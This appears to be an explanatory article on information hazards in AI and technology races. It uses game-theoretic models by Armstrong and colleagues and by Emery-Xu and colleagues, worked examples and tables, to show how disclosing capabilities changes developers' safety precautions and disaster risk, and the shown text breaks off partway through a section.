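# Information hazards from publishing or withholding capabilities in technology races

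## Technology races, safety trade-offs and information hazards

In a technology race, states, companies or research teams compete to be the first to build a new technology, and the winner takes all or most of the benefit. *AI race*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, treats the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence as one such race. Economists have modelled similar contests since the late 1970s, starting with firms racing for a patent, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on that work to model AI competition.

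In some races the technology can cause a disaster, and how likely that is depends on how careful its developers are. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) contrast these with ordinary arms races, in which states build more of a weapon they already know how to make. The main dangers of an ordinary arms race are war and wasted money, but a new pathogen or a very powerful AI system can cause a disaster in the laboratory or when it is first used, even without a war.

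### Why safety costs speed

A developer in a technology race usually has to give up some speed for safety, or some safety for speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) describes two forms of this trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. In the first, a team has a fully working AI system but needs another six months to design, install and test the means of controlling it. If the race is close, a team that spends those months may lose the lead to a less careful rival. In the second, making the system safe also makes it perform worse. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, the careful team is at a disadvantage even if it finishes on the same day.

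Safety and performance also compete for limited money and staff. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide a budget between the two, and use the term "safety tax". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "alignment tax" for the progress a developer loses by testing whether an AI system behaves as people intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race can shorten the total time available for such work, as well as divert resources from it.

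Safety precautions differ in how much they reduce performance. Some checks probably reduce it very little, and a few may even improve the product. In the models, however, every unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. This is a strong simplification, but it isolates the choice between safety and performance that matters in a race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a disaster hits all states equally. An engineered pathogen, for example, would spread beyond the state that made it. Companies can also share the harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster permanently ends the profits of both competing firms. A racer that cuts its precautions therefore keeps the whole gain in speed but shares the added danger with everyone else. This mismatch, which would not arise if a disaster hurt only the developer that caused it, can leave racers with less safety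 than any of them would have chosen for the group.

### Information that can do harm

A racer's beliefs about its rivals affect how much safety it is willing to give up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes how one company's announcement of a breakthrough puts pressure on competitors, who rush out their own releases and often cut short planned safety evaluations. Even if the announcement is accurate, competitors' responses to it can cause harm.

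*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk of harm that arises because true information spreads or might spread. In one of Bostrom's examples, demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible, even without sharing a blueprint, makes others more likely to succeed in building one because they now know it can be done.

In the bomb example, the information helps the imitator build something dangerous. In a race, information can cause harm even if it doesn't help anyone build the technology. For example, a laboratory might skip a month of testing because of what it read in a rival's test results.

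Information that poses a hazard may still be worth publishing. Bostrom argues that ignorance has its own dangers, often greater than those of knowledge, and that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. Clumsy secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable.

Much depends on what a developer publishes. In the 2017 paper, Bostrom treats openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree, and three of these matter most in a race.

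A developer can reveal how capable it is by publishing test scores and forecasts of its own progress, or by giving public demonstrations. This information helps governments and others to plan, but rivals also learn where the developer stands.

A developer can publish the methods behind its capabilities by releasing source code, algorithms or scientific findings. This changes the race itself, because laggards can copy the methods and catch up. Bostrom argues that if every AI developer had the same algorithms, their main remaining differences would be in computing power and data.

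A developer can also publish how dangerous its technology is and techniques for making it safer. Bostrom regards openness about safety techniques as plainly good, provided it does not reveal too much other information about the technology.

Publications often mix different kinds of information. For example, an evaluation of whether an AI system could help design a pathogen is both a warning about danger and a measurement of ability. The core models of information in technology races cover only the simplest case, in which racers learn each other's capability but no methods or safety techniques. Any change in risk in these models therefore comes only from changes in the racers' behaviour.

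### A race between two laboratories

This example uses invented numbers to explain the terms in these models. Two laboratories, North and South, are racing to build the same technology. Each starts with a capability, which is its ability to develop the technology, and then decides how much safety work to do. Capability reflects things like funds, staff and experience, which a laboratory cannot change much during a short race. North's capability is 0.8 and South's is 0.5.

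Each laboratory then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the technology works without disaster if that laboratory wins. For example, a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. In the basic version of the models, only the winner uses the technology, so only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster.

A laboratory's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and its chance of winning depends only on the difference between its performance and its rival's. If both choose full safety, North's performance is −0.2 and South's is −0.5. Suppose that each laboratory has an even chance when their performance is equal, that a lead of 0.1 raises the leader's chance to 57 percent, and that a lead of 0.3 raises it to 70 percent.

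Both laboratories value winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value they place on a rival's safe success depends on enmity, which measures how much a racer loses when a rival succeeds. At an enmity of 0, a laboratory does not care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced this set-up and leaves out values above 1, which would describe racers who prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success. Enmity here is 0.9, so a rival's safe success is worth 0.1.

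With full safety on both sides, South has a 30 percent chance of a payoff of 1 and a 70 percent chance of 0.1, an average of 0.37. If South lowers its safety level to 0.7, its performance rises to −0.2, level with North's, and its chance of winning rises to 50 percent. If it wins, the technology works safely only 70 percent of the time. South's average payoff is now 0.5 × 0.7 plus 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.40. South therefore gains on average by cutting safety, even after fully accounting for the risk of disaster.

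North's position has become worse, and it can recover a little by lowering its own safety level to 0.9.

| | North's safety level | South's safety level | North's chance of winning | North's average payoff | South's average payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take full precautions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 70% | 0.730 | 0.370 | 0% |
| South cuts safety | 1.0 | 0.7 | 50% | 0.535 | 0.400 | 15% |
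| North responds | 0.9 | 0.7 | 57% | 0.543 | 0.352 | 19% |

The cutting stops there. If the laboratories can change their safety levels only in steps of 0.1, neither can now do better by changing its own level while the other's stays the same. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. Both laboratories are worse off than they were under full precautions, including South, which made the first cut. But neither would gain by returning to full safety alone. South's payoff, for example, would fall from 0.352 to about 0.31.

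Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach an equilibrium by making small cuts to their precautions in response to each other's cuts. The models calculate the equilibrium directly, without the intermediate steps.

### What each racer knows

North and South could make these calculations because each knew both capabilities. Without that knowledge, the same two laboratories may choose differently. The models compare three conditions, and in all of them the racers know the level of enmity, the odds that go with a given lead, and the range of capability. This range is written μ (the Greek letter mu), which is the highest capability a racer could have, and every value from 0 to μ is equally likely. A larger μ makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners, because dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to performance. That is a large gain when capabilities run from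 0 to 1, but a small one when they run from 0 to 10.

Under public information, each racer knows its own capability and its rival's, so it can choose its safety level based on the gap between them. Neither racer observes the other's precautions, though each can reason about what the other will choose.

Under private information, each racer knows its own capability but not its rival's. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, North, at 0.8, knows it is more capable than four out of five possible rivals. South, at 0.5, knows only that its rival is as likely to be weaker as stronger. Each must choose a single safety level that makes sense against every rival it might face.

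In the no-information case, racers do not know anyone's capability, including their own. Because they all face the same choice with the same knowledge, they all choose the same safety level in the equilibrium the modellers study.

Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that this last condition came close to describing AI research at the time. Organisations knew what staff and computers they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead there, so they could not tell how capable they were. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the condition as a lower limit, because real states usually have at least some idea of how to build what they are racing for. It is a useful benchmark for measuring the effect of knowledge. It is hardly available as a policy, because a developer that has tested its own systems cannot decide to forget the results, so the practical choice is between private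 and public information.

Modellers compare the conditions by calculating the disaster risk, the probability that the race ends in disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the racers might have. The 19 percent in the example applies to one pair of laboratories. The average is a better guide for a general rule on disclosure, because the rule has to be set before anyone knows which laboratories will be racing.

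### Not knowing the rival and not knowing the result

Publication can show teams how capable their rivals are, but it cannot remove uncertainty about who will win, because research involves luck and a weaker team may happen on the right idea first. North and South knew each other's capability exactly, and North, with better performance, still lost 43 races in 100.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly a lead in performance determines the winner. When decisiveness is high, even a narrow lead almost guarantees victory, but when it is low, the outcome depends largely on chance. A race can combine any degree of decisiveness with any of the three information conditions. For example, two states might hide their programmes completely in a race that the better programme is certain to win, or publish everything in a race decided almost entirely by chance.

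The reward for cutting corners depends on both what a team knows about its rival and how much the cut improves its odds. South lowered its safety level because it knew how far behind it was and because closing that gap improved its odds by 20 percentage points. If the same cut had improved them by only two points, South would have done better to keep its precautions, however much it knew about North.

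In a plain-language account of their work from 2022, Emery-Xu and colleagues say that publishing capabilities can make developers either more or less careful. It can stop a developer from wrongly believing that it is behind and taking risks to catch up. It can also show two developers that they are nearly level, which tempts both to cut precautions for a small edge. Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model the better performer always wins, put their discussion under the heading "The curse of too much information". Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck and found that whether openness is safer varies with decisiveness, meaning how strongly a lead in capability determines the winner. Much therefore depends on how often racers are close together and how much a small edge is then worth to them.

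## The first model: the more capable side always wins

Armstrong and colleagues released *Racing to the Precipice* in 2013 as a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Its set-up is the one that North and South faced, except that luck plays no part. The racer with the highest performance builds the technology first, however narrow its lead.

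The model allows any number of racers, n. As before, each racer has a capability x between 0 and μ, which does not depend on anyone else's, and chooses a safety level s. The Greek letter η (eta) stands for enmity.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes μ as how hard the technology is to develop compared with how hard it is to make fully safe.

### What a small cut gains and costs

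To find an equilibrium, suppose that a racer lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε (epsilon). This has two effects.

The racer wins some races that it would otherwise have lost. Its own safe win is worth 1 to the racer and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − η, a difference of η. If the rival it overtakes has about the same safety level, the technology works with probability s whoever wins. Each extra win is therefore worth ηs.

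The racer also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway. This reduces its expected utility by ε times its chance of winning.

In equilibrium, the gain equals the cost. If the cost is still larger than the gain at full safety, the racer takes full precautions, so each formula below has a maximum of 1.

These two effects also explain why racers usually keep some precautions. *Superintelligence 28*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that the winner benefits from its own precautions, so a racer that spends nothing on safety is competing for something worthless. In the model, the value of an extra win, ηs, falls towards zero as s does.

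### Safety with no information

With no information, all racers choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning.

A racer that cuts its safety level by ε now also wins whenever its best rival was ahead by less than ε. Its own capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, so the chance that it falls in that narrow band just below the best rival is about ε/μ. The gain is therefore ηs × ε/μ, and the cost is ε/n. Setting them equal gives:

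s = μ/(ηn)

Safety rises with μ because a small cut in safety is less likely to change who wins when capabilities are spread widely. It falls with enmity because winning matters more. It also falls with the number of racers, since each one is less likely to win and so less likely to cause a disaster through its own cuts.

The enmity between North and South is 0.9. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, both laboratories choose a safety level of 1/1.8, or about 0.56.

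### Safety with private information

A racer that knows its own capability can choose a different safety level for each value of x. Armstrong and colleagues look for a single rule that every racer would follow. They assume that a more capable racer always has higher performance under this rule, so the most capable racer always wins. Their reason is that a racer whose extra capability reduced its chance of winning would do better to discard some of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues later proved that the assumption holds in their more general model.

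Each racer sets safety at a fixed fraction of its capability, s = kx, and the two-racer case shows how to find k. A racer's performance is x − kx, so each extra unit of capability adds only 1 − k to performance. Stronger racers use part of their advantage for safety, which narrows the gaps in performance. As a result, a racer that cuts safety by ε can pass rivals who are up to ε/(1 − k) more capable.

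The chance that the rival is in that band is ε/((1 − k)μ), and overtaking it is worth ηkx. The racer's chance of winning without the cut is x/μ, so the expected loss from the cut is ε × x/μ. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss cancels ε, x and μ and leaves ηk = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + η).

With n racers, any of n − 1 rivals could be in the band, which makes the gain n − 1 times as large relative to the cost. The general rule is:

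s = x/(ηn − η + 1)

Weak racers take the fewest precautions. A weak racer rarely wins, so cutting precautions rarely harms it, but a small cut could make it the winner in the few races where its rivals are also weak. North, with a capability of 0.8, chooses a safety level of 0.42, and South, with 0.5, chooses 0.26.

### Safety with public information

When racers know everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the leader and the second-placed racer matters. The leader wants as much safety as possible without giving its rival a reason to overtake it.

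Suppose that the leader's safety level is s. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the whole gap by cutting corners, so its own safety level must be just below s − Δ. It would then win for certain, with an average payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − η)s. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as the second payoff is at least as large as the first, which is true when ηs is no more than Δ. The highest safety level the leader can afford is therefore:

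s = Δ/η

North leads South by 0.3, so North's safety level is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. If North had chosen 0.4, South could have won with a safety level just under 0.1. Winning would have given South a payoff of almost 0.1, compared with only 0.04 from letting North win.

Armstrong and colleagues do not give the laggard's safety level, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it is (1 − η)Δ/η when the better performer is certain to win. For South this is 0.03. South's performance then equals North's, and the leader wins ties in the model. South never uses the technology, so its lack of precautions causes no disaster directly, but it prevents North from becoming safer, because North would lose if it added any safety.

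| What the laboratories know | North's safety level | South's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.56 | 0.56 | 44% |
| Only their own | 0.42 | 0.26 | 58% |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.03 | 67% |

For this pair, each step towards more information makes a disaster more likely. Other pairs would give different results. If North had led by 0.9 or more, public information would have allowed it to take full precautions.

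### Average disaster risk

Armstrong and colleagues use these safety levels to calculate the disaster risk in each condition.

| Condition | Disaster risk when μ is small | Disaster risk when μ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1 − μ/(ηn), for μ below ηn | 0 |
| Private information | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(ηn − η + 1)], for μ below ηn − η + 1 | (ηn − η + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Public information | 1 − μ/[η(n + 1)], for μ below η | 1 − μ/[η(n + 1)] + (μ − η)ⁿ⁺¹/[η(n + 1)μⁿ] |

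The formulas for small μ follow from two averages. The most capable of n racers has an average capability of nμ/(n + 1). Substituting this into the private-information rule gives the winner's average safety level, and subtracting that from 1 gives the risk. The gap between the top two racers averages μ/(n + 1), which gives the public-information formula in the same way.

When μ is larger, some winners reach full safety, so the simple averages no longer apply. The extra term in the public-information formula corrects for this by keeping a gap larger than η from counting as more than full safety.

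Suppose two racers have an enmity of 1, meaning each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and μ is 2. With no information, the safety level is 2/2, or 1, and the risk is zero. With private information, each racer's safety level is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk is 33 percent. With public information, the leader takes full precautions if it is ahead by at least 1, which happens in a quarter of races. In the other three quarters it cuts its precautions, often heavily, so the overall risk is 42 percent.

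If enmity and μ are instead both 0.5, the racers care less about who wins, but capability counts for little compared with cutting corners. With no information, the safety level is 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent. With private information, each racer's safety level is two thirds of its capability. The winner's capability averages only 1/3, so its safety level averages 0.22 and the risk is 78 percent. With public information, the leader's safety level is twice the gap. The gap averages 1/6, so the safety level averages 1/3 and the risk is 67 percent, which now makes public information safer than private information.

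The racers themselves lose from these higher risks. Bova and colleagues point out that all racers have the same chance of winning before anyone knows who is more capable, so each one's average payoff is proportional to the average level of safety. In the first example, the average payoff falls from 0.50 with no information to 0.33 with private information and 0.29 with public information, so on average every racer would be better off if none of them had learned anything.

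### Weak winners and close races

Private and public information are dangerous in different circumstances, which Armstrong and colleagues use to explain why public information is riskier when μ is large.

With private information, a racer takes risks only if its own capability is low. Since the most capable racer wins, the winner takes risks only if every racer's capability is low. The chance that a given racer falls below a fixed capability level is proportional to 1/μ, so the chance that all n do is proportional to 1/μⁿ.

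With public information, the leader takes risks whenever the second-placed racer is close behind, even if both are very capable. The chance of such a close race is roughly proportional to 1/μ, which shrinks much more slowly as μ grows.

For example, when two racers have an enmity of 0.5 and information is private, a racer cuts its precautions only if its capability is below 1.5. Both racers fall below that level in 9 percent of races if μ is 5, and in about 2 percent if μ is 10. With public information, the leader cuts its precautions if the gap in capability is below 0.5. That happens in 19 percent of races if μ is 5, and in about 10 percent if μ is 10.

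| Range of capability (μ), with two racers and an enmity of 0.5 | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.8% | 4.9% |

At this level of enmity, public information is safer until μ reaches about 1.7, and private information is safer above that. Risk falls in all three columns as μ rises, because cutting corners becomes less useful. As μ approaches zero, racers in all three conditions abandon all precautions.

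At the top of the table, where μ is small, private information is the most dangerous condition. The argument about weak winners and close races does not explain this result, which depends more on the bunching of performance. By cutting its safety level by 0.1, a racer with private information can overtake rivals up to 0.3 more capable when enmity is 0.5, but only up to 0.2 more capable when enmity is 1. Lower enmity therefore makes rivals easier to overtake even as it makes winning less valuable, so the risk with private information falls only slowly. If μ stays at 0.5 and enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk falls from 83 to 78 percent with private information, and from 83 to 67 percent with public information.

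Armstrong and colleagues write in the abstract that danger increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own, which goes further than these results. The formulas support part of this claim, since having no information is never riskier than having private or public information. But going from private to public information reduces the risk when μ and enmity are low, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper.

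They therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more when μ and enmity are low, and to keep their knowledge private when either is higher. They expect outsiders to have only limited influence over what teams know, and they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust a safety agreement would need. They think the technology itself largely determines μ, though funders could favour lines of research in which cutting corners brings little advantage.

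### More racers

More racers usually make the race more dangerous. With no information, each racer is less likely to win and so has less reason to be careful. With public information, adding racers between 0 and μ usually narrows the gap between the top two. The average gap is a third of μ with two racers and a sixth with five.

With private information, an extra racer has two opposite effects on safety. It increases competition, so every racer takes fewer precautions at any given capability. With an enmity of 0.5, a racer's safety level is two thirds of its capability when there are two racers, and one third when there are five. But the winner is the best of a larger group, so it is likely to be more capable, and more capable racers take more precautions.

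| Disaster risk with an enmity of 0.5 | Two racers | Five racers |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5, no information | 50% | 80% |
| μ = 0.5, private information | 78% | 86% |
| μ = 0.5, public information | 67% | 83% |
| μ = 5, no information | 0% | 0% |
| μ = 5, private information | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| μ = 5, public information | 9.7% | 22% |

When μ is small, even the best of five racers is weak, so the extra competition matters more and adding racers raises the risk. When μ is large, a disaster can happen only if every racer is weak, which is less likely with more racers. With an enmity of 0.5, the two effects balance when μ is about 3.8, and above that five racers are safer than two.

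The number of racers also changes how much harm disclosure does. When μ is 5, moving from private to public information roughly triples the risk with two racers and multiplies it by about 17 with five.

To make a race safer, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge rather than splitting teams up. Splitting would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a similar warning from a later model, in which strong competition between firms can make the race riskier.

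### The assumption of a certain win

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that the simple race model in Bostrom's book, a close relative of this one, matched real competition between AI developers. He thought firms might invest in safety out of self-interest if customers rewarded it, and that safety might even improve systems that work closely with people. He thought such a model was mainly useful for testing assumptions and inspiring richer models. Armstrong and colleagues are also cautious in the abstract of the 2016 version, where they make the lessons for AI development depend on whether their results persist in more realistic models.

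The results on information depend most on the assumption that the best performer is certain to win. When two racers are level, the smallest cut in safety can then turn a certain loss into a certain win. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online post based largely on joint work with Nuño Sempere, calls this jump a "cliff". A racer just below the edge can greatly improve its prospects by giving up almost no safety, so making the cut is always in its interest. According to the post, the same incentive exists even when racers would much rather see a rival succeed safely than suffer a disaster.

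According to the post, uncertainty about a rival's capability has an effect similar to uncertainty about who will win. A racer that does not know its rival's capability cannot tell at what point a tiny cut in safety would put it ahead, so such a cut improves its chances only slightly. Publishing capabilities reveals that point. Some of the danger from information in this model may therefore come from the rule that even a tiny lead decides the race.

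In the race between North and South, the chance of disaster was 19 percent when luck played a part. If the better performer is certain to win, the chance rises to 67 percent, even with the same capabilities, enmity and knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this certainty a "strong assumption" because it requires racers to know exactly how research will turn into results. Their own model relaxes it.

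## Adding chance to the race: the decisiveness parameter

Emery-Xu and colleagues published their model in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online in November 2023 and in print in 2024. The model keeps most of the set-up used by Armstrong and colleagues, but the racers are two states, and better performance makes victory more likely instead of certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that luck matters because researchers combine existing ideas in new ways and cannot know beforehand which combinations will work.

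### The payoff and the rule for winning

Call the two racers i and j, and their chances of winning pᵢ and pⱼ. Racer i's average payoff is:

uᵢ = sᵢpᵢ + (1 − η)sⱼpⱼ

The first term is for its own safe success and the second for its rival's, with the same values as before. A disaster is worth 0, so it adds nothing to the sum.

The chance of winning depends on performance, k = x − s, and on decisiveness, m:

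pᵢ = e^(mkᵢ) / [e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)]

Economists call a rule like this a contest success function because it converts contestants' inputs into their chances of winning. *Contest Functions*, a survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, lists uses in the study of advertising, lobbying, lawsuits, sport and war.

The formula is easier to read as odds. If racer i leads by d in performance, its odds of winning are e^(md) to 1. In the earlier race between North and South, m was about 2.8, so a lead of 0.1 gave odds of about 1.3 to 1, or a 57 percent chance of winning.

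Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed this logistic rule as an alternative to one based on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. A side that makes no effort still has some chance of winning under the logistic rule, whereas under the ratio rule it always loses to a rival that makes any. Extra effort under the logistic rule also has its largest effect when the sides are level. Hirshleifer thought this fitted military experience, where moving from slightly weaker to slightly stronger brings an enormous gain. The ratio rule would not work in the race model, because performance can be zero or negative.

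Luck can produce the same rule. Suppose each racer's result is its performance plus a random amount, and the better result wins. Jia and colleagues show that the logistic rule follows if the random amounts have a bell-like distribution called the extreme value or Gumbel distribution. If they follow the normal distribution instead, the chance of winning still depends on the difference in performance, but the rule has no simple formula, so the logistic curve is used partly for convenience.

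Conrad and Spaniel criticise the logistic rule for lacking decreasing returns to scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but reply that this should have little effect on states' behaviour, because states care so much about winning such races. For example, the United States spent more than 4 percent of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966.

### From a coin toss to a certain win

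| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 72% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% |
| 20 | 88% | 99.99% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% |

When m is 0, cutting safety would add danger without improving a racer's chances, so both racers take full precautions. At moderate values, the better performer is more likely to win but can still lose. As m grows towards infinity, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

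These values of m depend on the scale used for performance, on which one unit is the difference between taking full precautions and taking none. Luck typically shifts the result by about 1.8/m. That is 0.9 when m is 2, nearly as much as a racer could gain by dropping every precaution, but only 0.09 when m is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology, because they then know how resources turn into results. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), applies this to AI. A lead in capability is likely to be decisive if developers can reach a very powerful system by using more computing power with known algorithms, but it matters less if nobody knows which algorithms will work.

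### What a small cut in safety gains

The value of cutting safety depends on how quickly the chance of winning rises with performance. For the logistic rule, this marginal return is:

m × p × (1 − p)

When m is 6 and the racers are level, p is 0.5 and the return is 1.5, so lowering safety by 0.01 raises the chance of winning by about 1.5 percentage points.

| Lead in performance | Return when m = 2 | Return when m = 6 | Return when m = 20 |
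|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.001 |

The return rises in proportion to m when the racers are level. If they are 0.48 apart, it falls almost to zero in a very decisive race, because a small change in performance cannot overturn such a large lead. Hirshleifer points out that the return is the same for both sides, since anything that raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

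As in the model without luck, a cut harms each racer in proportion to its chance of winning, so it harms the laggard less.

Suppose that both racers take full precautions. Each extra win is worth η, so a small cut of size ε gains η × m × p × (1 − p) × ε and costs p × ε. Dividing both by pε shows that the cut pays when:

1 − p > 1/(ηm)

In words, a racer gains from cutting safety when its chance of losing is above 1/(ηm).

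This explains why a laggard may cut safety even when the return is tiny. Suppose m is 20, enmity is 1 and the laggard is 0.48 behind. With full precautions on both sides, its average payoff is less than 0.0001. A small cut improves its chances very little, but the gain still exceeds the loss. If the laggard instead lowers its safety level to 0.42 while the leader keeps full precautions, its average payoff rises to about 0.37, which gives the leader a reason to respond.

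### No information

As before, both racers choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. Neither can tell whether the race will be close, so each averages the marginal return over every possible pair of capabilities. If this average is R, a racer who cuts safety by a small amount ε gains ηsR × ε and loses ε/2. Setting these equal gives s = 1/(2ηR).

Emery-Xu and colleagues express R using a function F, which combines the spread of capabilities with luck. F(c) is the chance that a racer's capability, plus the difference between two random draws of luck, is below c. The average return is [F(μ) − F(0)]/μ, which gives their Proposition 1:

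s = μ / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)]), or 1 if this is larger than 1

For the logistic rule, F(μ) − F(0) equals [2/(mμ)] × ln cosh(mμ/2), where ln is the natural logarithm and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. This difference rises from 0 towards 1 as m grows. In the limit, the safety level is μ/(2η), the same as in the model without luck.

The disaster risk is 1 − s, because both racers take the same precautions and it does not matter who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues often use a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, which give these results:

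| Decisiveness (m) | Safety level | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 4.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.84 | 16% |
| Infinite | 0.80 | 20% |

Racers without information keep full precautions until the race is fairly decisive. Cutting precautions helps most in close races, but these racers cannot tell whether their race is close. North and South, whose capabilities range only from 0 to 1, would also take full precautions at their m of 2.8. When luck played no part, they chose a safety level of 0.56 with the same lack of information.

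### Private information

The table compares what a racer would gain and lose on average from a small cut in safety, per unit of safety given up, if every possible rival took full precautions. Each racer knows only its own capability, μ is 1.44, and enmity is 0.9. The comparison shows which racers cut safety first.

| The racer's capability | Gain when m = 2 | Cost when m = 2 | Gain when m = 6 | Cost when m = 6 |
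|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weakest) | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 0.72 (average) | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1.44 (strongest) | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

When m is 2, the weakest racer gains from cutting its precautions but the average racer does not. When m is 6, both gain, though the strongest racer would still rather keep its precautions, at least until it expects others to cut theirs. A racer that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble even if it knows nothing about its rival, so the weakest racers start cutting at an m of about 1.6, well below the 4.8 at which racers with no information start.

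Proposition 2 of Emery-Xu and colleagues gives a formula for the equilibrium:

s(x) = ∫ F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η, or 1 if this is larger than 1

The formula integrates F, raised to the power of the enmity η, from minus infinity to the racer's own capability x, then divides the result by F(x) raised to the same power. Safety rises with capability and falls with enmity. As m goes to infinity, F(c) becomes c/μ, and the formula reduces to x/(1 + η), the two-racer rule of Armstrong and colleagues.

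The formula is exact in that limit, where luck has no effect, but not at finite values of m. In the model, a racer chooses its safety level knowing only its capability, and luck acts afterwards. But the proof in the 2022 draft makes the rival's safety level depend on its capability after the adjustment for luck, which the rival cannot know when it chooses.

Shrinking the range of capability until all racers are equally capable confirms the problem. The racers then have nothing to learn from one another, so all three information conditions should give the same safety level. Proposition 1 and the solution for public information both give 2/(ηm), which is 2/m when enmity is 1. Proposition 2 gives 2 × ln 2/m, or about 1.39/m. When m is 6, the correct safety level is 0.33, but Proposition 2 gives 0.23. The published article has the same formula for Proposition 2.

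The calculation of disaster risk uses a similar shortcut, treating F(x) as the chance that a racer with capability x wins. Stronger racers take more precautions, which narrows their lead in performance, so they win less often than F(x) implies. The shortcut therefore lowers the calculated risk, while underestimated safety levels, as in the test, raise it. Risk figures from these formulas are approximations unless m is very large. The gains and costs in the table above do not depend on these figures.

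### Public information

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, with public information, there is exactly one equilibrium in which neither racer randomises its choice (Proposition 3). This equilibrium has no simple general formula, so they calculate it numerically.

The conditions behind it are simple, however. If neither racer is at full safety, setting the gain from a small cut equal to its cost gives:

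- for the leader, s₁ − (1 − η)s₂ = 1/(m × the leader's chance of losing)
- for the laggard, s₂ − (1 − η)s₁ = 1/(m × the laggard's chance of losing)

Here s₁ is the leader's safety level and s₂ the laggard's. The difficulty is that their chances of losing depend in turn on both levels.

Level rivals are the easiest case. Each has a 50 percent chance of losing and both choose the same safety level, so:

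s = 2/(ηm), or 1 if this is larger than 1

Level rivals take no risk as long as m is at most 2/η. With an enmity η of 0.9, that limit is about 2.2. Above it, safety falls quickly, to 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.11 when m is 20. As m goes to infinity, they drop all precautions.

Suppose the racers are unequal, with an enmity of 1, an m of 6 and a gap of 0.48. At that enmity, a racer gets nothing from its rival's success, so its safety level is 1/(6 × its chance of losing). The leader's safety level is then about 0.57 and the laggard's is about 0.24.

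We can check this by calculating each racer's chance of losing. The leader gives up 0.33 more performance for safety than the laggard does, which reduces its lead from 0.48 to 0.15. When m is 6, a lead of 0.15 gives it a 71 percent chance of winning and a 29 percent chance of losing. Its safety level should therefore be 1/(6 × 0.29), or 0.57, and the laggard's should be 1/(6 × 0.71), or 0.24. These match the safety levels we started with, so neither racer wants to change.

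The leader would have won 95 percent of the time if both had taken equal precautions, but it accepts a lower chance of winning in return for more safety. The laggard's cuts to its precautions bring the race close enough for small changes in performance to matter again. The marginal return rises from 0.30 at the original gap to about 1.2.

The chance of disaster is 0.71 × 0.43 plus 0.29 × 0.76, or about 53 percent. The same pair behaves differently at other levels of decisiveness:

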